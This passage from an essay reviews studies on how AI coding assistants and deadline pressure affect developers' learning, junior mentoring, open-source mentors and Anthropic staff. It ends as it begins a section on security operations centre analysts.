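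The two jobs also have different incentives. The agents earned bonuses for handling more chats per hour and for resolving them, and managers estimated that these bonuses made up 20 to 40 per cent of take-home pay. An agent who remembered a reply that solved a problem quickly could therefore earn more the same week. A doctor who misses a small adenoma usually hears nothing about it, and the patient may not develop cancer for years, if ever.

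The agents' bonuses put them under pressure to produce, and some apparently learned anyway. That fits the version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model in which people learn by doing the measured work. However, a bonus for speed encourages people to learn whatever makes them quicker, and the outage analysis measured only speed. If the agents had become worse at diagnosing unusual faults, chat length might not have shown it. Neither workplace seems to have set a target for AI use, so these studies can't show how such a target affects learning.

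### Developers and their own code

Software developers use AI in a way that resembles both jobs. Like the agents, they get a complete answer they could study and reuse. But they learn much less from a passing test than agents learn from a customer's reply, and a fault they miss may not appear for months. No company seems to have published records of how well its developers work without AI after using it for a long time. The closest evidence comes from experiments that include some professionals.

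In *More Code, Less Understanding?* (2026), Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues gave 69 people two programming tasks of up to 75 minutes each, one with any AI tools they liked and one without. Fourteen were professional developers, and the rest were students and researchers. After each task, a language model wrote questions about the person's own code, such as why they chose a particular approach. The researchers discarded the poor questions and graded the answers. People could look at their code while answering but could not use AI or search the web.

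With AI, the typical participant completed 84 per cent of the task, compared with 35 per cent without it. The typical share of correct answers was 87.5 per cent with AI and 100 per cent without. After adjusting for experience, the task and the length of the code, Martin-Lopez and colleagues estimate that using AI made a correct answer about six percentage points less likely. That drop is modest given that people with AI completed more than twice as much of the task. However, many people without AI answered everything correctly, so harder questions might have shown a bigger gap.

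Results also varied widely around the average. Bachelor's students understood their code almost equally well with or without AI. The worst results came from master's students who had to write a set of tests from scratch, the task on which AI helped most. Those with AI completed 90 per cent of the task on average, compared with 46 per cent for those without it, but answered only 55 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 93 per cent. These figures are rough because only about six students did this task in each group. Professionals also tended to answer fewer questions correctly after using AI, so experience did not fully prevent the effect.

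Someone who can explain code they wrote an hour ago may still be unable to repair it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested a skill closer to repair, finding errors, with 35 students, academics and developers. Each participant wrote one short piece of code alone and another with a chat assistant, then searched both for errors the researchers had planted. On average, people found 11 per cent more of the errors in the code they had written alone, and finished the search 20 per cent faster.

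People who relied heavily on an AI coding assistant and put little effort into the task understood their code significantly less well. Oertel and colleagues also describe a study by Qiao and colleagues in which 15 people used an AI coding assistant to change an existing program. They worked better with it but understood the program no better on average, though those who frequently checked the assistant's work understood more. Checking takes time, so a developer facing a deadline may skip it.

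## Interviews with developers about deadlines and time to learn

Experimenters can set a deadline and watch what people do for half an hour, but researchers have mostly had to ask developers how they respond to deadlines that their own managers set month after month. Not all of the answers support the fear that hurried staff will rely too heavily on AI. In one careful interview study, many developers said that a lack of time had made them use it less.

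### Two people on the same team

Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, studied why some developers use AI constantly while others with the same access hardly use it. They interviewed 54 developers in 27 pairs. The two members of each pair had the same manager, main programming language and level of seniority, but one used AI much more than the other. The pairing was meant to separate differences between developers from differences between their jobs, since an assistant may work well on one team's code and badly on another's.

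The researchers chose the pairs using eight weeks of logs from April and May 2025, which recorded the days each developer used GitHub Copilot, the company's approved coding assistant. The typical frequent user had used it on 33 days and the typical infrequent user on 5.5. Miller and colleagues identified the company as Microsoft in a talk in April 2026.

The interviewer spoke to the infrequent user first and then asked the frequent user about the same obstacles, without telling either that a teammate was taking part. One developer asked an AI agent to make a similar change in 15 files, found that the result wouldn't compile, and went back to "the slow and methodic way". A teammate also got poor results at first, when typing a few words as if into a search engine, but learned to explain the goal and what had already failed. Frequent users tended to treat the tool as a colleague who needed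 managing, and kept adjusting their approach when it failed. Infrequent users more often saw it as a software feature, and many quickly gave up on it after a failure.

### The Productivity Pressure Paradox

Time came up again and again in the interviews. Miller and colleagues combined what people told them into a cycle that they call the Productivity Pressure Paradox:

1. Managers give developers an AI tool and expect more output because of it.
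2. Managers tighten deadlines to match.
3. Developers have no time to learn how to use the tool well.
4. They go back to the methods they know and use the tool very little.
5. Output rises less than managers hoped, so the pressure continues.

A frequent AI user interviewed by Miller and colleagues said that management thinks "we should be much much more productive because we have these tools". *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), a survey study, quotes a developer who made the same complaint and added that non-technical colleagues sometimes see AI as a "magic ball". Another of Miller and colleagues' interviewees had tried Copilot a few times under deadline, become discouraged, and put it off until the work was done. A third called learning to write better prompts a chicken-and-egg problem. It would take time away from productive work, and nobody could say how many hours of learning would be needed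 before it helped.

This resembles the capability trap, except that the neglected capability is skill with the AI itself, including knowing which tasks to give it, how to describe them and when to distrust the result. Miller and colleagues did not study whether deadlines made anyone worse at programming. If anything, a developer who is too busy to learn Copilot and fixes the March sales report by hand gets more practice at programming.

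The evidence for the whole cycle is also weaker than the evidence for its parts. Miller and colleagues had no records of deadlines or output, so step 5 is based on what developers believed. As is common in interview research, they chose not to count how many people described each step, so readers can't tell how many people "many" refers to. Because the two members of a pair shared a manager, pressure from above can't by itself explain why one used AI so much more than the other. Researchers would have to compare teams under more and less pressure to find out whether tight deadlines reduce AI use, but this study compared people within teams.

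The logs counted only Copilot, so the infrequent group could have included people who relied on a different assistant. Of the 54 participants, 32 were senior engineers and only four held the most junior of the three job titles. People with years of practice have a familiar method to go back to, which a developer in her second month may lack.

Later records from the same company don't fit the cycle well. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) used logs on tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers to see who took up a new kind of AI agent in early 2026. The engineers who had been submitting the most code were the most likely to try the agent and to keep using it. Adopters merged about 24 per cent more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted through the four-month study. Submitting a lot of code isn't the same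 as working under tight deadlines, and the most active programmers may simply have had more uses for the agent. Still, many busy engineers evidently found time to learn it.

### Why a deadline can push people either way

If deadline pressure sends developers back to working by hand, it might protect their skills rather than erode them. Other developers report the opposite. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) draws on what practitioners have written about losing their understanding of their own code. "Deadline pressure always favors speed", one of them writes, connecting deadlines with the temptation to accept AI-generated code without examining it, because accepting it takes no effort and understanding it does.

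Both accounts can be right. As an invented example, suppose a developer can reliably finish a task by hand in four hours. An attempt with AI takes one hour, but she isn't yet good with the tool and it works only 40 per cent of the time. When it fails, she has to do the task by hand. Trying AI first takes her 3.4 hours on average, which is faster than working by hand, but 60 per cent of the time it takes five hours, which could make her miss a deadline.

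| Time allowed | If she works by hand | If she tries AI first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | Finishes in time | Finishes in time, and usually early if AI works |
| 4 hours | Finishes in time | 40% chance of finishing in time |
| 3 hours | Can't finish in time | 40% chance, or more if she keeps retrying |

A developer with five hours for a task has time to experiment with AI, and she gets better at using it. With four hours, the safe choice is to work by hand, as many of the developers Miller and colleagues interviewed described doing. With three, AI is her only chance of finishing on time, and if a test passes on the third attempt, she has no time left to find out why.

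A deadline that assumes people will use AI is like the three-hour deadline. The Productivity Pressure Paradox therefore applies to workplaces where managers have tightened the schedule but people can still barely meet it without AI. Once they can't, the same pressure should lead them to delegate work to AI. Better tools and more practice have a similar effect. If the AI worked 90 per cent of the time, most people would probably try it first even with four hours.

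The method developers find familiar has also changed since the spring of 2025. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers who already used Copilot inside their code editor were more likely to try the new agent but somewhat less likely to stay with it. Some may have gone back to the AI assistant they already knew. Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues surveyed 331 Microsoft developers in August 2026 for *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026). Of these, 89 per cent said AI helped them "quite a bit" or "a lot", and nobody said it didn't help at all. Only about 9 per cent of those invited replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. Even so, a hurried developer at such a company today probably turns to AI by habit.

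This is an inference from several studies, none of which tested it. A company could check its logs to see whether AI use rises or falls in the days before a deadline, and whether people ask for explanations less often. No company seems to have published such an analysis.

### Champions, examples and protected time

Miller and colleagues argue that employers should take responsibility for making AI productive, instead of leaving each developer to work it out between deadlines. They suggest several kinds of support, based on what interviewees said had helped or was missing.

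| Support | What it might look like | What developers described |
|---|---|---|
| Clear messages from managers | Leaders demonstrate how they use the tool | Some took encouragement as permission to experiment, but one heard only "use AI, use AI" |
| Champions | One or two experts on each team spend 10 per cent of their time helping colleagues | Champions who were open about failures gave people realistic expectations |
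| Team-specific examples | A shared page of uses drawn from the team's own code | Both members of one pair valued a colleague's step-by-step demonstration of a task the team often did |
| Shared learning | A chat channel for successes and failures, or weekly demonstrations | Some developers picked up tips daily, while one had never exchanged any with colleagues |
| Protected time | "AI Fridays", or learning time in each work cycle | One developer's organisation set aside three to five learning days a semester |

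Miller and colleagues call these supports "evidence-based", but the evidence comes from interviews, not from an experiment that gave the supports to some teams and withheld them from others. The interviews suggest that the effects vary. One developer found a co-worker's recommendations very motivating, while the other member of the same pair continued to use AI infrequently. More training isn't always better either. Another developer sometimes received more than ten invitations to AI learning sessions in a week and didn't feel like attending any.

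Murphy-Hill and colleagues provide some numbers on the influence of coworkers, which is roughly what champions are supposed to supply. Engineers had 216 per cent higher odds of trying the new agent if more than a quarter of their coworkers under the same manager's manager had recently used it than if none had. For someone who would otherwise have had a 10 per cent chance of trying it in a given week, that would mean about 26 per cent. Engineers whose manager used the agent had 82 per cent higher odds of trying it, but only 22 per cent higher odds of sticking with it. But coworkers in the same part of a company tend to do similar work, so the agent may simply have suited all of them.

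Miller and colleagues found that developers used AI too little, and designed their supports to increase adoption. A champion who shows the team how to generate a piece of a web page in minutes teaches them something useful, but also gives them a reason to stop building such pieces themselves. Protected time is more flexible, since a junior developer could spend a free Friday getting better at prompts or learning how the company's database stores dates. A manager who worries about competence would have to decide how developers should use that time.

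### Juniors who use AI for what they can check

Most of Miller and colleagues' interviewees had learned to program before they had an AI assistant. For *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed five interns and eight junior developers in Brazil who have had AI almost from the start of their careers. The interviewees had been in their jobs for between about four months and two years. Three worked in teams whose deadlines and workload estimates already assumed that people would use AI. Eight worked at companies that allowed AI but neither required it nor trained people to use it. One had structured training, and one had a senior colleague who disliked AI and taught him by hand.

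Bastos and Ribeiro found that these juniors chose between AI and manual work mainly by whether they could check the result, a pattern the researchers call verification-conditioned use. "I only use AI for things I already know how to do", one said, explaining that otherwise she couldn't tell whether the answer was right. The juniors typically used AI for page layouts, simple database operations, automated tests and the initial structure of a project. They avoided using it for decisions about a system's overall design and for business rules, the company's requirements for how its software must behave.

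If juniors really learn new things by doing them and save AI for what they already understand, much of the worry about over-reliance is misplaced. They would also be more careful than many people expect of beginners, and Bastos and Ribeiro argue that this is because mistakes have worse consequences for newcomers. The juniors said that deadlines and difficulty mattered less than whether they could check the work.

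The developers may not follow their rule of using AI only for familiar work as closely as they say. In the same interviews, most of them praised AI for letting them finish tasks in languages they hadn't mastered or connect libraries they had never used. One had used AI to add Google Maps to a program without understanding how the connection worked, and still felt uneasy after a colleague had reviewed it. Another, on a financial project, let AI write a business rule he didn't understand. The client noticed an error in it, and the team had to undo the change. His team was one of the three whose deadlines were set on the assumption that developers would use AI, but Bastos and Ribeiro don't say whether the deadline contributed to the mistake.

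Nearly all of the juniors also agreed that AI makes people dependent, but nearly all denied that it had happened to them. Bastos and Ribeiro acknowledge that they recorded what people say about themselves, which may differ from what they do. Interviews are a poor way to detect habits that people don't notice or would rather not admit.

The juniors were more candid about what they had stopped doing. One now hardly ever reads documentation. Another expects never to become as good a programmer as people who learned without AI, because what you learn from the assistant is "much more forgettable" than what you learn by making a mistake and searching for the cause. Shen and Tamkin explained the results of their trial in much the same way.

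Some developers had found ways to keep learning. One refused to use any function until she understood what it was for. Others questioned the assistant's suggestions, rewrote its code themselves or practised on exercise websites without it. These habits did not depend on experience, since an intern four months into the job had rules much like those of a developer with a year. But they all take time. Bastos and Ribeiro point out that juniors who check answers keep their competence but work more slowly than those who accept them unchecked. A schedule that assumes AI speed leaves little time for checking.

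The study can't show how much difference such schedules make, because three people are too few to compare with the other ten. It was also an undergraduate project, and one person did the analysis. The researchers recruited participants largely through personal contacts, mostly in one region of Brazil.

### Questions that no longer reach a colleague

In 12 of the 13 interviews, juniors said they no longer asked senior colleagues how to write something. They still asked about business rules, project conventions and design. One said he now asks much better questions because he has already worked through the basics with an AI assistant.

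This saves senior staff time and may make the remaining conversations more interesting. But colleagues also learn from simple questions what the person asking doesn't know. When the developer fixing the sales report asked why an order from 31 March was dated 1 April, her colleague learned that nobody had told her how the database stores times. An AI assistant might have answered her equally well, but her colleague would not have discovered the gap. Bastos and Ribeiro suggest that mentors may now have to test basic understanding deliberately.

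Developers elsewhere are relieved by the same change. A Microsoft developer in Choudhuri and colleagues' survey was pleased to be able to learn "without bothering my boss or my peers". Chen, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commit* that developers at the bank BNY Mellon valued no longer having to interrupt people one by one for help. Juniors can also find it embarrassing to ask, and an assistant removes both the embarrassment and the conversation with a colleague.

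### Reading error traces

Chen and colleagues studied how a company should measure the effect of AI on its developers. In their survey of 2,989 engineers at the bank, which did not cover learning, 86 per cent of those who answered were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot, yet about 60 per cent said it saved them less than an hour a week. Satisfaction and time saved were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect match). Nearly 400 people were very satisfied even though they said Copilot saved them at most half an hour a week.

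Technical expertise and a sense of owning one's work came up as longer-term concerns in interviews with 11 of the bank's technical staff. The usual measures of productivity miss both. One mid-career developer recalled having to go through "tons and tons of stack traces" before AI, and said this helped later. When a program fails, it prints a stack trace, which lists the calls between parts of the code that led to the failure. A developer works backwards through the list to find where something first went wrong, and learns along the way how the parts of the system fit together. An AI assistant can now read the trace and propose a fix, so a junior developer can skip this work. A manager worried that new team members who see code working will "just accept it".

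Ownership matters for a similar reason. Another developer said that people who have written most of a program know where to look when it breaks. Juniors in Brazil also spoke about ownership, and one felt that credit for his work belonged more to the tool than to him. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* reports that some students lost their motivation when working with AI. If junior developers also lose motivation when employers decide how they must use AI, pressure could reduce learning even where people have time to learn.

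However, these 11 interviews can't show how common any of this is. Only three of the interviewees were in their first three years, and the worries about juniors that Chen and colleagues quote come mostly from more experienced staff. People often believe that the hard way they learned was the right way. The interviewees also disagreed. One manager shared the concern but thought some skills might fall out of use, as handwriting has, and another said AI made it easy to look up examples of unfamiliar security topics.

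Choudhuri and colleagues heard much more about gains. About a third of the Microsoft developers said AI helped them understand or learn things faster, including finding their way around unfamiliar code and summarising long documents. One said they could start work on a new codebase within 30 minutes instead of several days. Another had AI set up a series of learning steps and challenges. But the survey had asked what AI now let people do that they couldn't do before, which encourages positive answers.

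Choudhuri and colleagues distinguish between what developers can do with AI and what they understand. In their view, a developer who stays engaged can turn what they do with AI into their own skill and will need less help next time, while one who doesn't may become a "hollow orchestrator" who approves work they can no longer judge. Their survey can't show how many developers are in either position, because a developer who understands a new codebase after 30 minutes would have written much the same answer as one who only feels that they do.

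## Interviews with mentors and senior engineers

Mentors also have to find out whether a developer understands their work or only feels that they do, and AI assistants have made this harder. Xing and colleagues studied how mentors are coping in Google Summer of Code, which has paired newcomers with volunteer mentors in open source projects since 2005. Newcomers apply with a written plan, and those whom an organisation accepts receive a stipend and have to pass two evaluations. Many of the mentors are former participants.

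The researchers read the mentors' private mailing list from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to March 2026. They found 15 threads about AI and mentoring, with 194 replies, involving mentors from 25 organisations. All of the threads date from March 2025 or later, so mentors apparently had little to say about AI for more than two years after ChatGPT's release. In June and July 2026 the researchers interviewed 15 mentors and administrators, chosen from 132 people who had answered a questionnaire. Five liked the use of AI in open source development, four disliked it and six were neutral.

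### What a finished task used to show

Many organisations give applicants small starter tasks to see what they can do. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the applicants understand a project's code. Before AI assistants, 90 per cent of those who understood it could finish the task, and 20 per cent of the others finished by luck or copying. An applicant who finished therefore had an 82 per cent chance of understanding the code. If AI raises those completion rates to 95 and 90 per cent, the chance falls to 51 per cent, and the mentor learns almost nothing from the task.

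A mentor can recover the lost information by asking everyone who finished to explain their solution on a call. If 90 per cent of those who understand their code can do this, compared with only 20 per cent of the others, an applicant who finishes and explains the solution has an 83 per cent chance of understanding the code. The mentor is about as sure as before, but has had to hold a lot of calls.

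The mentors gave similar accounts. One received proposals that still contained the AI assistant's reply, "here is the proposal you asked for". Another chose an applicant whose proposal looked right, then found that the applicant could not use Git, the standard tool for recording changes to code. An organisation that used to sort applicants by giving them tasks of varying difficulty now has to meet more of them in person. Another watches applicants write code over a shared screen.

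### From teaching to checking

The same thing happens after selection, when newcomers start submitting code. One mentor said he could no longer trust that a person had checked the code. Another described changes of 5,000 lines that newcomers expected him to review within two days. A third ran extra tests whenever a newcomer disclosed using AI, and estimated that this made reviews 20 or 30 per cent longer.

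An increase of that size can use up all of a mentor's teaching time, because mentors teach only in the time left after checking contributions. A mentor who has five hours a week and spends an hour checking each of four contributions has one hour left to teach. If each check takes 25% longer, the mentor has no time left.

Mentors spend some of their time enforcing rules about AI, which differ between organisations. One mentor said that every other week somebody on the mailing list asked whether to fail a newcomer for breaking them. Several mentors linked this work to fatigue or lost motivation. The mentor of an organisation with fewer than ten regular contributors said the organisation had left the programme because of the extra work from AI: "It is just not in our bandwidth". Another organisation skipped a year because it had too few mentors, though Xing and colleagues don't attribute this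 to AI.

Mentors also lose something they valued. The mentor whose organisation left remembered debugging with a newcomer as hard mental work that they both learned from. A newcomer told another mentor that they couldn't submit any more changes "until my AI limit renews".

This gives a believable account of how AI can use up teaching time, but one withdrawal doesn't show that mentors are leaving in general. Mentors with strong views or bad experiences may post more on a mailing list. Google, which runs the programme and employs three of the six researchers, presumably knows how many mentors return each year. The study doesn't report those numbers, which would be a much better test of whether the programme is losing mentors.

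Mentors also reported benefits from AI. One used it to prepare introductory material and answer newcomers' questions faster. Others had an AI reviewer read the code first so that newcomers got some feedback immediately, though one mentor found that it caught syntax errors but missed errors in the project's logic. A mentor who used AI to transcribe meetings and summarise code changes said he would have struggled to find time to mentor a few years earlier. If his experience is common, AI may make it possible for some people to mentor, even as it exhausts other mentors.

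The researchers interviewed no newcomers, so they can't tell whether a newcomer who stops asking questions is handing everything to an AI assistant or getting good explanations from it.

### Who wrote it, or who can explain it

The organisations' rules on AI ranged from a complete ban to open encouragement. Xing and colleagues argue that a rule's strictness matters less than what it requires the mentor to find out.

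| | Rule about who wrote the code | Rule about who can explain it |
|---|---|---|
| What the mentor has to establish | Whether AI produced it | Whether the newcomer understands it |
| How | Clues such as emoji, outdated components or very large changes | Questions about why the newcomer chose this approach and how they checked it |
| What a failure leads to | A dispute that the mentor usually can't settle | A gap that the mentor can teach next |

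Mentors thought rules about authorship were close to unenforceable, because clues can justify a closer look but can't prove that AI wrote something. A rule that newcomers must be able to explain their work was easier to check. A mentor who suspected that a newcomer had used AI could ask, "Why did you choose to do it this way?" The answer showed whether the newcomer had met the rule, and the conversation was also a form of mentoring. If the mentor in the five-hours-a-week example spends half of the checking time on such conversations, two and a half hours still go to something close to teaching.

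The organisation that left the programme had a strict ban on AI. Its mentor looked for signs of AI use but banned people only on definite proof, which he said was nearly impossible to get. The ban may have added to the work that drove the organisation out, but such a tiny organisation might have run out of time under any rule, and it's impossible to tell from one case whether the ban contributed.

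When one mentor asked newcomers why they had made a change, they replied with an answer that AI had written. The question therefore works best in a live conversation, which takes longer to arrange and is harder for volunteers in different time zones. A newcomer might also prepare by asking an AI assistant to explain the code, but then having to explain it has led them to use AI to understand their work, which is presumably what the mentor wanted.

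The reviewer of the fix to the March sales report could ask the developer why her new line changes the time. If she had just submitted the AI assistant's fix, she probably couldn't answer, and the reviewer would know what to explain. But if the fix is due that afternoon and the test passes, the reviewer has a good reason not to ask.

Nobody has tested whether projects that require explanations produce more capable contributors. Xing and colleagues used their findings to build a framework that helps organisations choose a rule their mentors have time to enforce. For example, it recommends limiting each newcomer's open submissions when reviews pile up. The framework is too new for any organisation to have used it for a full season.

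### Questions that go to the AI first

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of it in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). On average, they said they used Claude for 59 per cent of their work and got 50 per cent more done because of it.

Many employees now asked Claude before asking a colleague. One asked far more questions than before but sent 80 to 90 per cent of them to Claude. Another needed the team's help 80 per cent less but called the remaining 20 per cent crucial. Some were glad not to take up their colleagues' time, while others disliked hearing "have you asked Claude?" when they went to a person. About half said they worked with their teams as much as before.

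Some senior engineers found they had fewer chances to teach. One was sad that "more junior people don't come to me with questions as often", but thought juniors got better answers and learned faster. This may be right, since Claude is always available and never gets impatient. But seniors then hear less about what juniors don't understand.

People who use AI a lot tend to share this optimism. Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 Claude users outside the company, and 68 per cent said they learned more with AI. Users who delegated whole tasks to Claude and users who worked through tasks with it were about equally likely to say this. Their answers are hard to reconcile with the experiments, in which people who delegated learned less, unless users judge their own learning poorly. Soderstrom and Bjork's review suggests that they often do, and Anthropic says that the survey doesn't rule out a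 loss of skill.

Anthropic sells the tool its employees were asked about, and they were answering their employer. The first question in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* is for the respondent's name. Anthropic acknowledges that people may have exaggerated the benefits as a result, and that those with strong opinions were more likely to respond. The regrets are therefore more convincing than the praise. The survey has no question about mentoring or asking colleagues for help, so the findings on those topics come only from the interviews, and it is unclear how many senior engineers "some" refers to.

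Anthropic doesn't describe any target for AI use at the company. Its staff chose a tool they liked, and some still stopped asking one another for help. Google Summer of Code has no employer who demands AI use either. Colleagues can therefore ask one another fewer questions, and checking can take time away from teaching, without any pressure from management. Targets and tight deadlines may make both problems worse, but neither set of interviews can show by how much.

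### The supervision problem

More than half of the Anthropic staff said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work to Claude. They had to watch and check the rest. This creates what Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude, but those skills may fade if they let Claude do the coding.

One security engineer recalled a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior. Only someone with experience would have seen the danger. Staff also missed the things they used to learn by accident from the documents and code they read while debugging. Some engineers now do an occasional task without Claude to stay in practice. Others weren't worried. One admitted to losing skills but said they would come back if needed, and another doubted that programming would ever go back to how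 it was before AI.

The argument depends on two claims, that supervising AI takes skill and that using AI erodes that skill. A much larger set of records gives the first claim some support. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude read each session and rated how well the user understood the task, based on how precise their instructions were, what they asked Claude to verify and who corrected whom. It also judged whether the session had succeeded. The strictest measure of success required hard evidence, such as passing tests.

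| User's rated understanding of the task | Sessions with verified success | Verified success after running into trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 4% |
| Intermediate or better | 28–33% | 15% for experts |

Novices gave up without producing any code in 19 per cent of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else.

Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, and experts do only a little better. If this is right, the supervision problem mainly affects juniors. A senior engineer whose skills fade from expert to intermediate would still supervise Claude nearly as well, while a junior who delegates from the first day may never get past novice.

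Expertise here also means understanding the task itself, which is different from skill at programming. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people in other occupations. By this standard, an accountant who knows that an order placed late on 31 March belongs in the March report brings expertise to that repair, even if she has never written code.

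The same model rated both understanding and success from the same transcript, so a user may look more knowledgeable simply because the session went well. The study also can't count faults that appear weeks later, and experts may be most valuable for catching those. The evidence from Anthropic for the second claim, that skills fade, is what employees report about themselves.

### Anthropic in June 2026

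AI took over much more of the company's coding in the following months. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. The typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It expects that people will eventually stop writing code and only review it, and that human review will then be the bottleneck.

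Part of the answer may be to let AI do the checking. Claude now reviews every proposed change to the company's code before anyone merges it. In a test on past incidents with claude.ai, the company's chat service, this review would have caught about a third of the faults that caused them. Human reviewers had missed all of the faults. An AI reviewer that good reduces the need for human supervision, which weakens the case for maintaining the skills that supervision requires. But it would still have missed about two-thirds of the faults, which people had to find and fix.

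An employee quoted by Anthropic described days when everything breaks, "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Another wrote that colleagues used to owe one another small favours, such as for help with a script. Help from Claude creates no such debt, the employee wrote, but "each of these is a lost bid for human collaboration".

*Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic has tried to bring employees back together with hackathons (events where staff build things together) and pair-programming lunches. Fiona Fung, who leads the Claude Code team, considers both a success and says she learns something whenever she watches a colleague work. This sounds like the learning by taking part that Lave and Wenger described. But a company spokesperson said that pairs used to work through a hard problem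 together and now mostly see how a colleague uses the AI tools. A junior who attends these lunches may become much better at directing Claude without learning much about how the company's systems work.

### Juniors at work and seniors reading over their shoulder

In most of these interviews, people describe from memory how they or others use AI. For *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) also watched some juniors work and showed records of that work to senior engineers. In the summer of 2025, they recruited ten engineers with at most a year of full-time experience and ten with at least five years, from many kinds of companies. Sixteen of the 20 said their employers actively encouraged them to use AI, and some had to use particular tools regularly.

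Five of the seniors helped design a realistic repair task in which a web application froze without showing an error because of three separate faults. Each junior then had 30 minutes to fix it with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Cursor had one mode for answering questions about the code and another for editing it. Five of the juniors fixed all three faults, four fixed one or two, and one fixed none.

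Time affected how the juniors used the tool. Four said they would not have used AI if they had had much longer, and two who preferred to ask questions switched to letting the agent make the changes because time was short. This is some of the most direct evidence that a deadline moves people from engaged use to delegating, which is the first link between pressure and competence. But the evidence is very thin, because it comes from two people in a 30-minute exercise where nobody had more time. Another junior switched because the question mode seemed to assume that the application worked. One of the two who switched because of time went back after the repair to ask how each fix worked and took notes, so people can still learn after delegating under pressure if they have some time left.

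Five other seniors then each read the work of two juniors, including everything the juniors had typed to the AI, spending 12 minutes on each junior. They noticed things that the finished code could not have shown. One described a junior's repeated prompting without reading the answers as a "prompting spiral". Another inferred from a junior's basic question about one function that the junior felt overwhelmed by the code. Several recognised good habits, such as asking how the code worked before changing it.

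Feng and colleagues propose "Prompt & Code Reviews", in which a junior would submit two or three prompts that shaped the solution and a short explanation in their own words. A senior would read these with the code. This would show a mentor how the junior had used AI, which a manager cannot see from finished tasks. But nobody has tried it in a workplace, and juniors might choose only the prompts that make them look thoughtful. One of the five seniors objected, comparing it to questioning people about what they had looked up on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

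### Mentors who ask, and reviewers who tire

The most experienced people in this study wanted to teach by asking questions. One senior asks juniors why they chose an approach and what they expect to see next, partly because he thinks AI models agree with people too readily. Another missed hearing juniors' theories, because they now message him that something doesn't work without guessing at the cause. Feng and colleagues think seniors will increasingly leave factual questions to AI and concentrate on asking questions that develop a junior's judgment.

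This is close to what the Summer of Code mentors do when they ask newcomers to explain their code, and it has the same drawback. AI can produce "tons of code", as one senior put it, and a tired reviewer may stop taking it all in or trust a junior too much. A junior at a payments company said that seniors were usually too busy to review code thoroughly. Another junior recalled that a mentor ended their time together by suggesting ChatGPT for any further questions.

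The juniors still wanted to ask people some questions. One asked colleagues why the code was the way it was, because the reason for a decision is often "sitting in someone's head". Another said the company's own AI tools sometimes gave wrong answers because its internal documents were sparse. An AI assistant can't pass on knowledge that nobody has written down, so this knowledge will probably be lost first if seniors stop talking to juniors.

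Feng and colleagues recruited people through LinkedIn and personal contacts, all the seniors were men, and the seniors and juniors did different tasks, so the study can't show how common its findings are.

### Volunteers and paid seniors

Mentors in open source projects and senior engineers in companies describe much the same strain, but they can respond to it differently. Volunteers can leave, and the people running the programme notice. Paid senior engineers can't easily refuse to review code, but they can review it less carefully. Reviewers seem to have done this at the company that doubled its output, where they approved many more changes without comment. An employer could lose much of its mentoring this way without any senior engineers leaving.

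Mentoring often means giving a junior a task that the mentor could have done alone. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* asked senior engineers about such cases and what the mentor had given up. Volunteers mentor in their evenings and out of goodwill, but employers can pay for the time. A company can count the hours as work, lower a mentor's output target to match, or give the mentor fewer people to look after.

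Companies also know their juniors better than volunteer mentors know their applicants. One Summer of Code mentor said that an AI-written application didn't worry him if the applicant had a record of good contributions. New applicants have no such record, so the volunteers put a lot of effort into selection. A manager can judge a junior from months of meetings, mistakes and conversations, and can ask in person about a puzzling change.

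The employer that could pay for mentoring also sets the deadlines. The open source mentors answer to nobody for how much code they merge, and many of them mentor because they like to teach. When a senior engineer with an output target asks a junior why a fix works, the time spent doesn't count towards the target. Some senior engineers may also doubt that the junior will stay. In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, more than a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose their job within a year above 60 per cent. Most of those fears are probably exaggerated, but they give a senior engineer another reason to fix the fault alone.

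## Studies of security work

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and investigates anything suspicious. It often receives more warnings than it can properly look into, so its staff work under time pressure. Juniors learn the job by sorting those warnings, repetitive work that employers are keen to give to AI. If pressure to use AI harms learning, a SOC is a good place to look for the harm. Researchers have studied how SOC staff use AI, but none seems to have tested what working analysts can do without it after months of using it.

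### How analysts learn by sorting alerts

A SOC's software collects records of logins, running programs and network connections, and checks them against detection rules. Each rule describes a suspicious pattern, such as one account logging in from two distant countries within an hour. When the records match a rule, the software raises an alert. Most alerts are harmless, but someone has to check them to find the ones that aren't.

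Junior analysts, or "tier 1", do this sorting, which security staff call triage. They decide whether an alert is harmless and how urgent it is. They close the harmless ones with a short written explanation and escalate the others to more experienced analysts, who can investigate further and stop an attack. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied staff at eSentire, a security company where senior analysts also take malware apart, search for attacks that no rule has caught, and mentor the others.

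Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe triage from the inside. Two of them worked as tier 1 analysts in the SOC of a large university during a 14-month study. When a computer on the network contacted a suspicious outside address, an analyst typically had to:

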